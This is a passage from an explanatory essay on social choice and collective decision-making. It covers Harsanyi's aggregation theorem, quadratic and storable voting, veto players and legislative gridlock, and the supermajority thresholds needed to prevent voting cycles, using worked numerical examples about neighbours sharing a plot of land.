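Under the theorem, equality adds nothing to the value of an outcome. If Ana and Dev have equal weights, the garden, which gives Ana everything and Dev nothing, is exactly as good as the playground, which gives each of them half. It is also as good as the coin toss. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a toss is fairer than handing one person the prize, because it gives both a chance. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to reject the assumption that the group's preferences obey expected utility theory.

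### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Harsanyi's assumptions do not determine the weights. Ana's choices look the same if we multiply all her utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, so we cannot tell from them whether her garden matters more than Dev's car park. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of the group, but that observer would still have to compare being Ana with a garden to being Dev with a car park.

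Arrow ruled out comparing welfare between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen proved that without such comparisons, Arrow's impossibility persists even if we can measure the strength of each person's preferences. If we can compare people's gains, adding up welfare satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. Comparing levels of welfare is enough for a different rule, maximin, which chooses the option that leaves the worst-off person best off.

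Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 turns the sum back into a majority vote when there are only two options. Each of the 100 people then gains exactly one unit from getting their way, so *x* wins by 60 to 40. Rescaling can also be unfair when there are more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about counting a modest person content with cheap food as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

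### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between gambles, so they reflect people's caution as well as how much each outcome would benefit them. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights.

Suppose the garden would give Ana 64 units of well-being and Dev 4, while the playground would give them 25 and 36. The garden has the larger total, by 68 to 61. Suppose also that both are so cautious that they value a certain 25 units as much as a coin toss between 0 and 100. The square root of well-being then describes their choices under risk. With equal weights, these square roots add up to 11 for the playground and 10 for the garden, so Harsanyi's sum can favour an option that produces less total well-being.

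Harsanyi dismissed Sen's distinction as a "camouflage operation". If Sen agreed that a society should maximize this sum, Harsanyi saw no point in refusing to call it welfare. Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", offers a better reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham never settled what would make one gain in well-being exactly twice another. If "well-being" had no precise scale, Harsanyi cannot have mistaken his utilities for the true scale, and he was free to propose them as a way to make the term precise.

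That answers the charge of confusion, but someone who finds the figures of 64 and 25 meaningful can still ask why Ana's dislike of gambling should affect a choice that involves no gamble. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem's relevance. They start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that are certain, assume that it can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, and arrive at a weighted utilitarian sum. Their critics are likely to resist that assumption.

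### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the odds in each lottery. Members of real groups often disagree about the odds as well as the goals, and then the theorem no longer applies.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each would rather fight if his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer the duel, and the Pareto principle requires society to prefer it too. But one will win and the other will lose, whoever is the better shot, so if their utilities count equally, the total is −4, compared with 0 for not fighting.

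People can agree on what to do only because their disagreements about values and about facts cancel out. Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some hope the bridge will end their traditional way of life and expect that it will. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to change little. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build it.

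Differences in both beliefs and values can make it formally impossible to combine members' preferences. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1993) assumes that the group, like each member, acts on one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, a weak Pareto principle forces the group to adopt a single member's probabilities or a single member's utilities. Under the strong Pareto principle, no solution exists. These results have exceptions, such as when all members share the same beliefs.

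The usual remedy is to weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. The group's utilities are then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose counting a unanimous preference only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. The duel fails that test because no estimate of the odds gives both men a five-in-six chance.

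Agreement about probabilities can mislead too. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so both tell an observer that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. The observer knows that only someone who drew white would say so, and correctly concludes that the number is two, an even number.

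In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) criticize the 2004 remedy because averaging people's beliefs throws away private information of this kind. They derive the weighted sum of utilities from a condition that doesn't constrain the group's beliefs, so a group can decide how much each member's interests count and use a different method to work out the facts.

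### Letting voters show what matters most

If a group simply asks its members how much they care, each has a reason to exaggerate. Two voting systems discourage this by giving each member a limited number of votes to use across several decisions.

Storable votes, proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, let voters save votes on one question and use them on another. Suppose the 100 people also face a second question, on which the same sixty oppose the same forty. The sixty care three times as much about the second question as about the choice between *x* and *y*, while the forty care three times as much about the choice between *x* and *y*. Under ordinary majority voting, the sixty win both decisions. If everyone instead casts one vote on each question and adds one bonus vote to either, the forty use theirs on *y*, which wins by 80 votes to 60, and the sixty use theirs on the second question,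 which they win by 120 to 40.

Under quadratic voting, casting *n* votes on a question takes *n*² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four. In the example, the forty would each use 90 credits on *y*, for about 9.5 votes, and 10 on the second question, for about 3.2. The sixty would do the reverse. *y* would win by about 379 votes to 190, and the sixty would again win the question they care about more.

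The square matters because it makes each extra vote more expensive than the last. Suppose a voter values winning at *v*, believes that each vote raises the chance of winning by *q*, and loses *λ* in utility for every credit spent. The best number of votes is the one that maximizes

*qvn* − *λn*²

which is *n* = *qv*/2*λ*. If *q* and *λ* are the same for everyone, a person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, and the side with the larger total value wins. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that no other cost function has this property. It also shows that *q* is not in fact the same for all voters when everyone votes strategically, but that the resulting inefficiency vanishes as the electorate grows. *Voting Squared* (2015) recommends the system for politics, partly because supermajority rules, an older way to protect minorities, can cause gridlock.

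### Tests in the laboratory and in California

In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2003) had groups of two, three and six students vote on series of two or three proposals. A computer told each student how much money a proposal was worth to them, and they earned that amount if their side won. For two voters and two proposals, theory predicted that groups would earn 93.7% of the highest possible amount with storable votes, 90% with ordinary voting and 60% if a coin toss decided. For six voters, the predictions were 96.6% with storable votes and 95.1% with ordinary voting. For three voters, theory predicted no gain from storable votes, because ordinary voting would already achieve 97.3%. Ordinary voting does worse in even-sized groups, where ties are broken at random.

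The students' earnings came very close to these predictions, and storable votes beat ordinary voting in 10 of 13 sessions. All three exceptions involved groups of three. Few students followed the theoretically best strategy, but nearly all cast more votes when more money was at stake, and that seems to have been enough to produce these results.

Casella and Sanchez tried both systems on real political questions. In 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four ballot proposals on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Participants divided 100 points among the proposals according to importance. Half then received one bonus vote. The others used a simplified quadratic system that let them cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2.

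Neither system changed any result. The researchers then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each half of the sample. They measured success on a scale where random decisions score 0% and always choosing the side with more points scores 100%.

| Result in the simulations | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Electorates in which a minority won at least one proposal | 35% | 30% |
| Average score under the new system | 85% | 98% |
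| Average score of majority voting in the same half | 71% | 94% |
| Electorates with a minority win in which total welfare fell, using participants' actual votes | 28% | 36% |

Both systems scored higher on average than majority voting, though the differences were not statistically significant. But minorities often won when they should not have, as the last row shows. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic half, 40% chose the single heavy vote, when their own points implied that 24% should have. Giving everyone 100 points also treats all participants as caring equally overall, and whether they do is the hardest question.

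### Collusion, dishonesty and wealth

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls collusion the system's most concerning flaw. Suppose Ana and Dev have 100 credits each and care about different questions. Acting alone, each can cast ten votes on their own question. If both agree to split their credits evenly between the two questions, each question gets about 14 votes instead of ten. Larger groups gain more. Ten people can cast one vote each using 10 credits in total, while one person would need 100 credits to cast ten votes. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) warns that secret deals can in this way bring back a flat rate of credits per vote.

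Such deals are fragile, because Ana could accept Dev's help and then spend all her credits on her own question. Partners have more reason to keep their word if they expect to cooperate again, so *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) suggests changing the voters frequently. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) points out that coordination increases people's joint influence under most voting systems, including quadratic voting, and that in politics it amounts to forming a party. But under quadratic voting, an organized group has an extra advantage over scattered voters who care just as much.

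Limiting the number of votes each person has does not guarantee honesty either. A voter who expects to win easily on the question they care about most does better to use their votes on a closer one. In the California survey, 74% of participants with a bonus vote used it on the proposal they had rated most important. A group could let members choose whether to report how strongly they care, but *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) finds that this does not improve the worst-case guarantee, because everyone might decline to report. Ignoring the reports that people do make can still lead to a much worse decision.

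Wealth matters most in the original version of quadratic voting, where people buy votes with money. If losing a dollar hurts Dev a tenth as much as it hurts Ana, his *λ* is a tenth of hers, and he buys ten times as many votes for a wish of the same strength. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits removes that advantage, but the votes then no longer measure whether one person cares more than another. If *x* against *y* is the only question on the ballot, everyone spends all their credits on it and *x* wins, just as in a majority vote. With more questions, the credits show what each voter cares about most, but a person who cares deeply about everything has no more influence than one who hardly cares. Many people would call that fair in an election, though it may not produce the largest total welfare.

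## When does disagreement leave the status quo in place?

The neighbours' plot can stay vacant because no use of it suits everyone who must agree. But groups also fail to make changes that every member would welcome, and vetoes alone cannot explain that.

### Vetoes on a line

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the idea to compare political systems. A new law in Greece needs parliament's approval, while a new law in the United States normally needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president.

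Suppose a town has a local tax rate of 8% and can choose any rate from 0% to 10%. Two parties must both agree to a change. One ideally wants 4% and the other 6%, and each prefers rates closer to its ideal. The first party therefore prefers any rate between 0% and 8% to the current one, and the second prefers any rate between 4% and 8%. The rates that both prefer, those between 4% and 8%, form the winset, the set of options that can defeat the status quo under the rule in force. In general, a party with ideal *v* prefers everything between *q* and 2*v* − *q* to a status quo *q*.

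If the parties instead want 2% and 9%, one will accept only rates below 8% and the other only rates above it. No change is acceptable to both, so the winset is empty and the rate stays at 8%.

Adding a veto player whose position is between those of two existing ones doesn't change which proposals can pass. A party that wants 5% prefers any rate between 2% and 8% to the status quo of 8%, and that range includes every rate that the parties at 4% and 6% would both accept. The same holds for any party between them, because a party prefers a lower rate *x* to 8% exactly when its ideal rate is below the midpoint between *x* and 8%. If 4% and 6% are both below that midpoint, so is every rate between them. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed" and proves a similar result for decisions about several issues.

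A president's veto can therefore matter a great deal or not at all. When President François Mitterrand of France faced a right-wing majority in parliament, he refused to sign its ordinances, a type of government decree. The majority then had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. A president from the majority's own camp would not have added any obstacle.

The size of the winset depends on the status quo as well as on how far apart the parties are.

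| Ideal rates of the two parties | Current rate | Rates that both prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 6% | 8% | between 4% and 8% |
| 4% and 6% | 5% | none |
| 2% and 9% | 8% | none |
| 2% and 9% | 10% | between 8% and 10% |

Wide disagreement is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep the status quo in place. When the options lie on a single line, the status quo survives if it lies between the outermost veto players, because any change would move it further from what one of them wants. The range between them, where no position can be beaten, is called the core. For example, parties whose preferred rates are only two points apart cannot change a rate of 5% if it lies between those preferences. Parties seven points apart can still agree to lower a rate of 10% if they all prefer a sufficiently lower one. Wider disagreement enlarges the core, which makes the status quo more likely to fall inside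 it and survive.

In an earlier article, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), Tsebelis claimed that change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Extra veto players make change harder only if they are not absorbed. For example, suppose a parliament has five equal parties, and any three can pass a law. The parliament is then the only veto player. If three parties form a fixed coalition and each must approve every bill, there are three veto players instead of one, and fewer changes can pass.

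The claim about unity applies to bodies that decide by majority. A chamber with varied members contains many possible majorities, and a proposal needs the support of only one. If the members are nearly identical, all those majorities want much the same thing. Under a supermajority rule the effect reverses, because varied members struggle to assemble enough votes to pass any proposal.

A member who rejects every proposal can increase the share of the other members who must agree, even if the rules stay the same. With six equal parties, a majority is four. If one party always votes no, four of the other five must agree. Someone like Ben, who won't bargain over living soil, has the same effect on a committee that wants to pave it.

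### The gridlock interval in the US Congress

In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, Krehbiel (1996) applies similar reasoning to the US Congress. He calls it gridlock when a majority of legislators wants a change but does not get it.

Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end debate, so 41 of the 100 senators can block a bill by refusing to end it, a tactic known as the filibuster. *Revolving Gridlock*, a book that builds on Krehbiel's theory, works out which policies this rule protects. If senators are ranked from most liberal to most conservative and current policy lies between the positions of the 41st and 60th, the 41 most liberal can block any move to the right, and the 41 most conservative can block any move to the left.

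The president's veto lengthens this gridlock interval. Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, so 34 senators can uphold it. Under a conservative president, the interval runs from the 41st senator to the 67th, because the 34 most conservative senators can uphold a veto of any bill that moves policy left. Under a liberal president, it runs from the 34th to the 60th. A moderate president may sign bills that the 34 senators at one end dislike, which makes the interval shorter.

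A policy can also drift out of the gridlock interval. A 1977 law raised the minimum wage in stages to $3.35 an hour, where it stayed through the 1980s while inflation reduced what it could buy. In 1988, 53 senators voted to end debate on an increase, seven short of the 60 needed. By 1989, the wage had fallen so far behind what most of Congress wanted that an increase became law under a Republican president.

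Krehbiel's theory predicts gridlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, since that party seldom has 60 senators. According to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026), Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, and some of them want to weaken the filibuster. But Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that President Trump's veto could make even sweeping reform ineffective until 2029. This is because ending the filibuster would move only the liberal end of Krehbiel's interval, from the 41st senator to the middle of the Senate. Policy would become easier to move to the right, but moving it to the left would still need the 67th senator's support.

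Gray and Jenkins (2017) acknowledge in *Pivotal Politics and the Ideological Content of Landmark Laws* that tests of whether a longer interval means fewer laws have given mixed results. In any case, the interval explains only why a majority may fail to get its way, since every change it rules out would displease somebody who can block it.

### When today's agreement becomes tomorrow's status quo

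People may reject a change they all want now because they fear being unable to reverse it later. For example, both left and right may want higher public spending in a recession, but in ordinary years the left wants high spending and the right wants low spending. If a law stays in force until both sides agree to replace it, the right may refuse to raise spending in a recession for fear that the left will later refuse to cut it.

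Dziuda and Loeper (2016) analysed this problem mathematically in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. As a simple example, suppose 45% of years are recessions, 45% are booms and 10% are ordinary. In a recession or boom, both sides want the same policy, and each gains 2 units from it compared with the alternative. In an ordinary year, each side gains 1 unit from getting its own way. Both value a benefit next year at 99% of its value now. Spending is high when a boom arrives, and the left must decide whether to agree to a cut.

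If the left expects the right to restore spending in the next recession, agreement costs it little. The cut will hurt the left only in any ordinary years before the next boom or recession, an expected loss of about 0.11 units against an immediate gain of 2. But if the left expects the right never to restore spending, the cut is permanent. Its harm in future recessions cancels out its benefit in future booms, which leaves an average loss of 0.1 units a year from ordinary years. Over the whole future, the expected loss is

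0.1 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 9.9

The left therefore refuses. When spending is low in a recession, the right refuses an increase for the same reason. Each side's refusals give the other good reason to refuse, so spending never changes, even though the two sides agree in nine years out of ten.

Deadlock is more likely when both sides are patient. If they valued next year's benefits at only 90% of this year's, the future loss would be 0.9 units, and the left would accept the cut. If they care enough about the future, the loss will exceed 2 units no matter how rarely they disagree.

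In this example, the sides could also cooperate if each trusted the other to do so. In Dziuda and Loeper's fuller model, where conditions vary by degrees, trust may not be enough. Each side rejects changes that would benefit it only slightly, because the benefit wouldn't make up for a weaker bargaining position. Policies then last longer, which gives both sides a reason to reject changes with larger benefits too. In some cases, patient players never reach an agreement, even if their preferences are arbitrarily similar.

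Each side chooses which policy to defend based on how its preferences differ from the other's. Suppose two conservatives both favour low spending in most years, but one is slightly less conservative. That one will still defend high spending, because the status quo matters only in years when the two disagree, and in those years the less conservative one prefers high spending. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) notes that legislators' votes may therefore misrepresent their ideology. An observer who inferred their values from their votes could greatly overestimate how much they disagree.

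A rule that requires more people to agree slows change by giving more people the power to refuse and by making each of them more reluctant to give up a favourable status quo. In Dziuda and Loeper's model (*Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, 2018), this reluctance disappears under simple majority rule because the median member can reverse a decision at any time. They conclude that theories like Krehbiel's, which leave out members' worries about the future, underestimate how much checks and balances slow change.

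The remedy is to stop each agreement from becoming the new status quo. If the spending cut expires after a year and the old level returns automatically, the left can take its 2 units without risking anything later. Britain's income tax similarly lapses unless Parliament renews it each year. In a 2011 version of their paper, Dziuda and Loeper prove that with a suitable fixed default for each set of conditions, total welfare is at least as high as when every agreement becomes the new status quo.

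But the two sides may not agree on that default. The left would like spending to return to a high level whenever a law expires, and the right would like it to return to a low one. Expiry dates are most useful for temporary problems, because when conditions last for many years, a single default may not suit them and the group must keep voting to override it.

### When people hide what a change is worth to them

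If members can pay one another, they might use payments to end a deadlock. Suppose Dev wants a parking space beside Ana's house. If the space is worth more to him than it costs her, he could pay her enough that both would gain. But Ana has a reason to exaggerate her cost and Dev to understate his benefit, and each may hold out for a better price until the deal fails.

If an outsider charged Dev the cost Ana reports and paid Ana the benefit Dev reports, neither could improve their own payment by lying. But if the space is worth $80 to Dev and costs Ana $50, Dev pays $50 and Ana receives $80, so the outsider must supply the missing $30. More generally, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that when a buyer and a seller have independent, private values and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary scheme secures every worthwhile deal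 without an outside subsidy.

The theorem does not show that most of the gains from trade are lost. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) finds that at most half are lost if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The theorem also assumes that people's attitudes to money don't depend on how much they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that fully efficient deals are possible if people are risk-averse enough or if wealth affects their choices enough.

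Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person's gain or loss is known only to them and is independent of the others'. They showed that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows.

Suppose 1,000 residents are considering a playground that costs $100 per resident. Each privately values it at $300 or nothing, with equal probability, so the total benefit almost certainly exceeds the cost. Everyone must consent, so the town cannot charge people who say the playground is worth nothing to them. A resident who values it at $300 can say the same and hope others will pay.

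Her lie slightly reduces the chance that the town builds the playground. But under any rule that treats residents alike, one report among 1,000 can change that chance by at most about 2.5 percentage points, which is worth less than $8 to her. The town cannot get her to pay more than that on average. Since half the residents pay nothing, it would collect less than $4 per resident on average, and it could afford the playground less than 4% of the time.

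In a group of five, each report matters much more. With the same values and cost per person, the playground would be worth building about 81% of the time, but the best voluntary scheme would get it built only about 54% of the time. A compulsory tax would solve the problem in both groups, but only by taking away the veto of people who gain nothing from the playground.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

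People can also agree on a change and still delay it because they disagree about who should pay for it. In 1991, the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen modelled this as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. They wanted to explain why governments postpone fixing their public finances even when everyone knows it is necessary.

Suppose the neighbours' plot floods, and Ana and Dev both want a drain. Whoever gives in first will pay $600 more than the other. Each month of flooding costs Ana $50 and Dev $30, but neither knows the other's cost. Waiting another month is worthwhile for Ana if the chance that Dev gives in that month is above 50/600, or about 8%. For Dev, the threshold is 30/600, or 5%.

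As the months pass, each learns that the flooding cannot be hurting the other very badly, and becomes less hopeful that the other will give in. Ana is under more pressure, so she gives in first. If that takes six months, the two have together lost $480, and Ana still pays the larger share. If she had known Dev's cost from the start, she would have had little reason to wait. This is gridlock in the strict sense, since both would have been better off agreeing to the same split six months earlier.

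The two sides delay longer when the loser has to pay much more than the winner, and they settle sooner when waiting hurts them both more. A severe crisis may therefore produce a reform that a mild one did not, even if nobody's values have changed. Splitting the cost equally could also remove the reason to wait, provided both sides accept an equal split as fair.

LegBranch's *The Senate is gridlocked but not for the reason you might think* also explains the filibuster as a contest of endurance. Minority senators cannot talk forever, so a determined majority could outlast them, and gridlock arises only when neither side will make the effort. That argument is persuasive if the minority must keep talking. But as Greene explains, senators can now block a bill without doing so, by voting against an end to debate. Delay then takes the minority little effort, and the majority may be unable to outlast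 it.

### What vetoes protect

A veto also prevents a majority from making other people worse off. Suppose five neighbours would each pay $100 for a project that gives Ana, Ben and Carla $150 each and gives Dev and Emil nothing. The first three could pass it by majority and gain $50 each, while Dev and Emil would lose $100 each, so the group would lose $50 overall. A unanimity rule would stop the project, because compensating Dev and Emil would take $200, more than the $150 the other three would gain in total.

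James Buchanan and the economist Gordon Tullock made this case against simple majority rule in 1962. Dziuda and Loeper, who reach the opposite conclusion about supermajorities, explain that Buchanan and Tullock's argument applies to separate projects that benefit some members at everyone's expense, while their own applies to lasting policies that need to adapt as conditions change. A group could therefore reasonably require broad consent for such projects and use expiry dates or a lower threshold for lasting policies.

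Vetoes also make policy predictable. A company deciding whether to build a factory may care less about the exact tax rate than about whether the rate will last. Tsebelis notes that economists often value a government's ability to commit itself to a policy, while political scientists tend to value its ability to respond to new problems. He does not call stability good or bad in general, because whether people want the status quo to last depends on whether they like it. He also warns that judges and officials may make policy if a legislature cannot, so policy may still change despite a veto, but with different people deciding.

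Even people who like the status quo can lose something by always keeping it. Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that a society that defers to existing policy may never learn whether the alternatives are better. If Dev blocks the playground because he fears the noise, nobody will find out how noisy it would have been. They could find out with a one-year trial, and if the plot returned to its old use automatically afterwards, Dev could agree to the trial without giving up his veto over what comes next.

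## How large a majority should a decision require?

Supermajority rules require more votes than a simple majority, but fewer than unanimity, to change the status quo. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) lists two purposes for them. They protect the status quo from accidental majorities, such as one that exists only because a few members are ill, and they prevent cycles.

The neighbours whose majority votes run in a circle could end the cycle by requiring four votes out of five for any change. Only a switch from the playground to the garden has that much support, so a garden or a car park, once built, would stay. The outcome would then depend on which of the two they built first, and either way three of the five would want to replace it but be unable to.

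### How high must the threshold be?

Suppose *n* people choose among *T* options, and each change needs *d* votes. A cycle is a series of at most *T* changes that ends where it began. Nobody with consistent preferences can support every change in such a series, so each of the *n* people must withhold support from at least one. But a change that passes can lack the support of at most *n* − *d* people. A cycle therefore requires

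*n* ≤ *T*(*n* − *d*)

and it becomes impossible once *d* exceeds (*T* − 1)/*T* of *n*. For three options, that means more than two-thirds of the votes. For ten options, it means more than nine-tenths.

When policies vary by degrees, like a tax rate or the position of a tap, the number of options is infinite and this formula is no help. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that the number of separate issues then sets the limit. With *m* issues, an unbeaten option exists for every possible preference profile only if

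*d* > (*m*/(*m* + 1))*n*

The proof assumes that the available policies form a region with definite limits and no gaps or dents. It also assumes that nobody's preferences jump between nearly identical policies, and that nobody ranks a mixture of two policies below both of them.

With one issue, the formula requires more than half the votes, in line with Black's result about the median. With two issues, it requires more than two-thirds. Exactly two-thirds is too low in the example of the three neighbours and the water tap, because two of them can always agree to move the tap. Wherever it stands inside the triangle formed by their doors, some pair can bring it closer to both of them by moving it straight towards the line between their doors. With three issues, the worst case is four people whose ideals lie at the corners of a triangular pyramid. Three of them can always gain by moving the policy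 towards the face between their ideals, so the threshold must exceed three-quarters.

If all three neighbours must agree to move the tap, it stays wherever it already is in the triangle, even if that is Ana's doorstep, 60 metres from each of the other two doors. A threshold high enough to guarantee stability can make one side's favourite as hard to change as a compromise.

Greenberg's threshold soon becomes impractical as the number of issues grows. François Mitterrand campaigned for the French presidency in 1981 on 110 propositions, and if each were a separate issue, the threshold would be 110/111, or about 99%. Yet Crès and Ünver (2005) point out in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* that constitutions and company charters rarely require more than about 70%. One reason may be that ideology links issues. They cite research by Keith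 Poole and Howard Rosenthal in which two dimensions accounted for more than 80% of the variation in votes in almost every US Congress. If candidates can only take positions along a few such dimensions, the effective number of issues is small. It stays small only while the issues remain linked, and Riker argued that losers have a motive to separate them.

### When opinions have a common centre

The worst cases behind Greenberg's formula put everyone at a corner and nobody in between. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a much lower threshold is enough if members' attitudes are sufficiently similar. In the simplest case, this holds if each person prefers policies closer to his or her ideal, people's ideals fill a region without gaps or dents, and the density of ideals halfway between any two points is at least the average of the densities at those points. Caplin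 and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, later weakened these conditions and showed that the mean voter's favourite position is safe under a 64% rule.

Suppose many households live evenly spread over the triangular field, and the tap stands at their average position, (20, 20). A rival spot attracts every household on its own side of a line halfway between the two spots. The rival does best if that line runs just beside the tap and parallel to one edge of the field. The line then cuts off a smaller triangle at the opposite corner, with sides two-thirds as long and therefore 4/9 of the area. The rival wins almost all of the remaining 5/9, or 55.6%, and no rival can do better. With *m* issues, the smaller copy has sides *m*/(*m* + 1) as long, and the threshold becomes

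1 − (*m*/(*m* + 1))^*m*

The required majority rises with the number of issues but never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%. The threshold is slightly different for populations that are denser in the middle than at the edges, but the ceiling is the same if they meet the density condition above.

| Number of issues | Greenberg: any spread of opinion | Caplin and Nalebuff: even spread |
|---|---|---|
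| 1 | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 2 | more than 66.7% | more than 55.6% |
| 3 | more than 75% | more than 57.8% |
| 10 | more than 90.9% | more than 61.4% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 63.2% |

A divided population may not meet the second assumption. If the households live in three equal clusters around the three doors, any two clusters can outvote the third, so the threshold must again exceed two-thirds to prevent cycles. Two like-minded camps produce no majority cycle, so a 64% rule isn't needed to prevent one. The rule would still let a camp with 40% of the votes block every change it disliked, which may be good or bad.

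### Who gains from a higher threshold?

Most supermajority rules favour the status quo by design, but Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, point out that they need not. A symmetrical rule requires two-thirds for either option, including the one already in force, so it often gives no verdict. A group that can wait may accept that, but one that has to act needs a fallback, which then has the advantage that the symmetrical rule was meant to remove.

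If members must keep voting until one side reaches the threshold, requiring more than a simple majority shifts power from the middle member to more committed ones. Kwiek analyses a committee choosing between two proposals in this way, where every round of delay hurts everyone. Suppose nine members are ordered from the keenest on the first proposal to the keenest on the second. If five votes are enough, the fifth member decides. If seven are needed, the first proposal needs the seventh member's vote and the second needs the third member's. The outcome then depends on which of these two gives in first, much as Ana and Dev waited each other out over the drain.

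Dasgupta and Maskin (1998) give a general argument for simple majority in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*. They say that a rule works well for a given set of possible rankings if it respects unanimous preferences, treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and produces no cycles except through exact ties. They prove that whenever any other rule works well, simple majority does too, and that every other rule fails in some case where simple majority works. But if the group may treat options differently, the most robust rule is a form of unanimity in which the group puts the options in a fixed order of precedence and keeps the earlier of any two unless everybody prefers the later one. The case for simple majority therefore depends partly on whether the status quo deserves special treatment.

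A threshold can also change while a vote is open. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) works out when to end an online vote, such as those held on Polkadot, a blockchain network. The lead required depends on turnout and shrinks as the deadline approaches, because fewer votes remain that could reverse the result. This guards against accidental majorities without permanently raising the threshold.

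### External costs and decision costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock asked which threshold a self-interested person would choose before knowing which side of future disputes he or she would be on. They distinguished two costs. External costs are the harm a person suffers from decisions that others make against his or her wishes. They fall as the threshold rises, and they reach zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the threshold, because more people must agree and each has more reason to hold out for concessions. If *E*(*k*) and *D*(*k*) are the two costs when a change needs *k* votes, the best rule minimizes

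*E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

Suppose each of the five neighbours is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, and an unwanted change costs $200. The decision costs below are invented, but they rise with the threshold, as Buchanan and Tullock expected.

| Votes required | Chance that a proposal passes against Ana's wishes | Expected external cost to Ana | Decision cost to Ana | Total |
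|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | $94 | $2 | $96 |
| 2 | 34% | $69 | $5 | $74 |
| 3 | 16% | $31 | $12 | $43 |
| 4 | 3% | $6 | $30 | $36 |
| 5 | 0% | $0 | $80 | $80 |

Here Ana should prefer a rule of four votes. If an unwanted change cost her only $20, she should prefer to let any one neighbour decide. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, give the example of an academic department buying a pot of coffee, which hardly justifies consulting a majority of the staff. According to the theory, then, a group should use different thresholds for different kinds of decision, because a single rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

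The calculation leaves out the good changes that a high threshold blocks. The economist Joel Guttman objected in 1998 that unanimity would stop a project that greatly benefits most people but slightly harms a few. Miller and Vanberg reply in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, so some version of the project could win everyone's consent.

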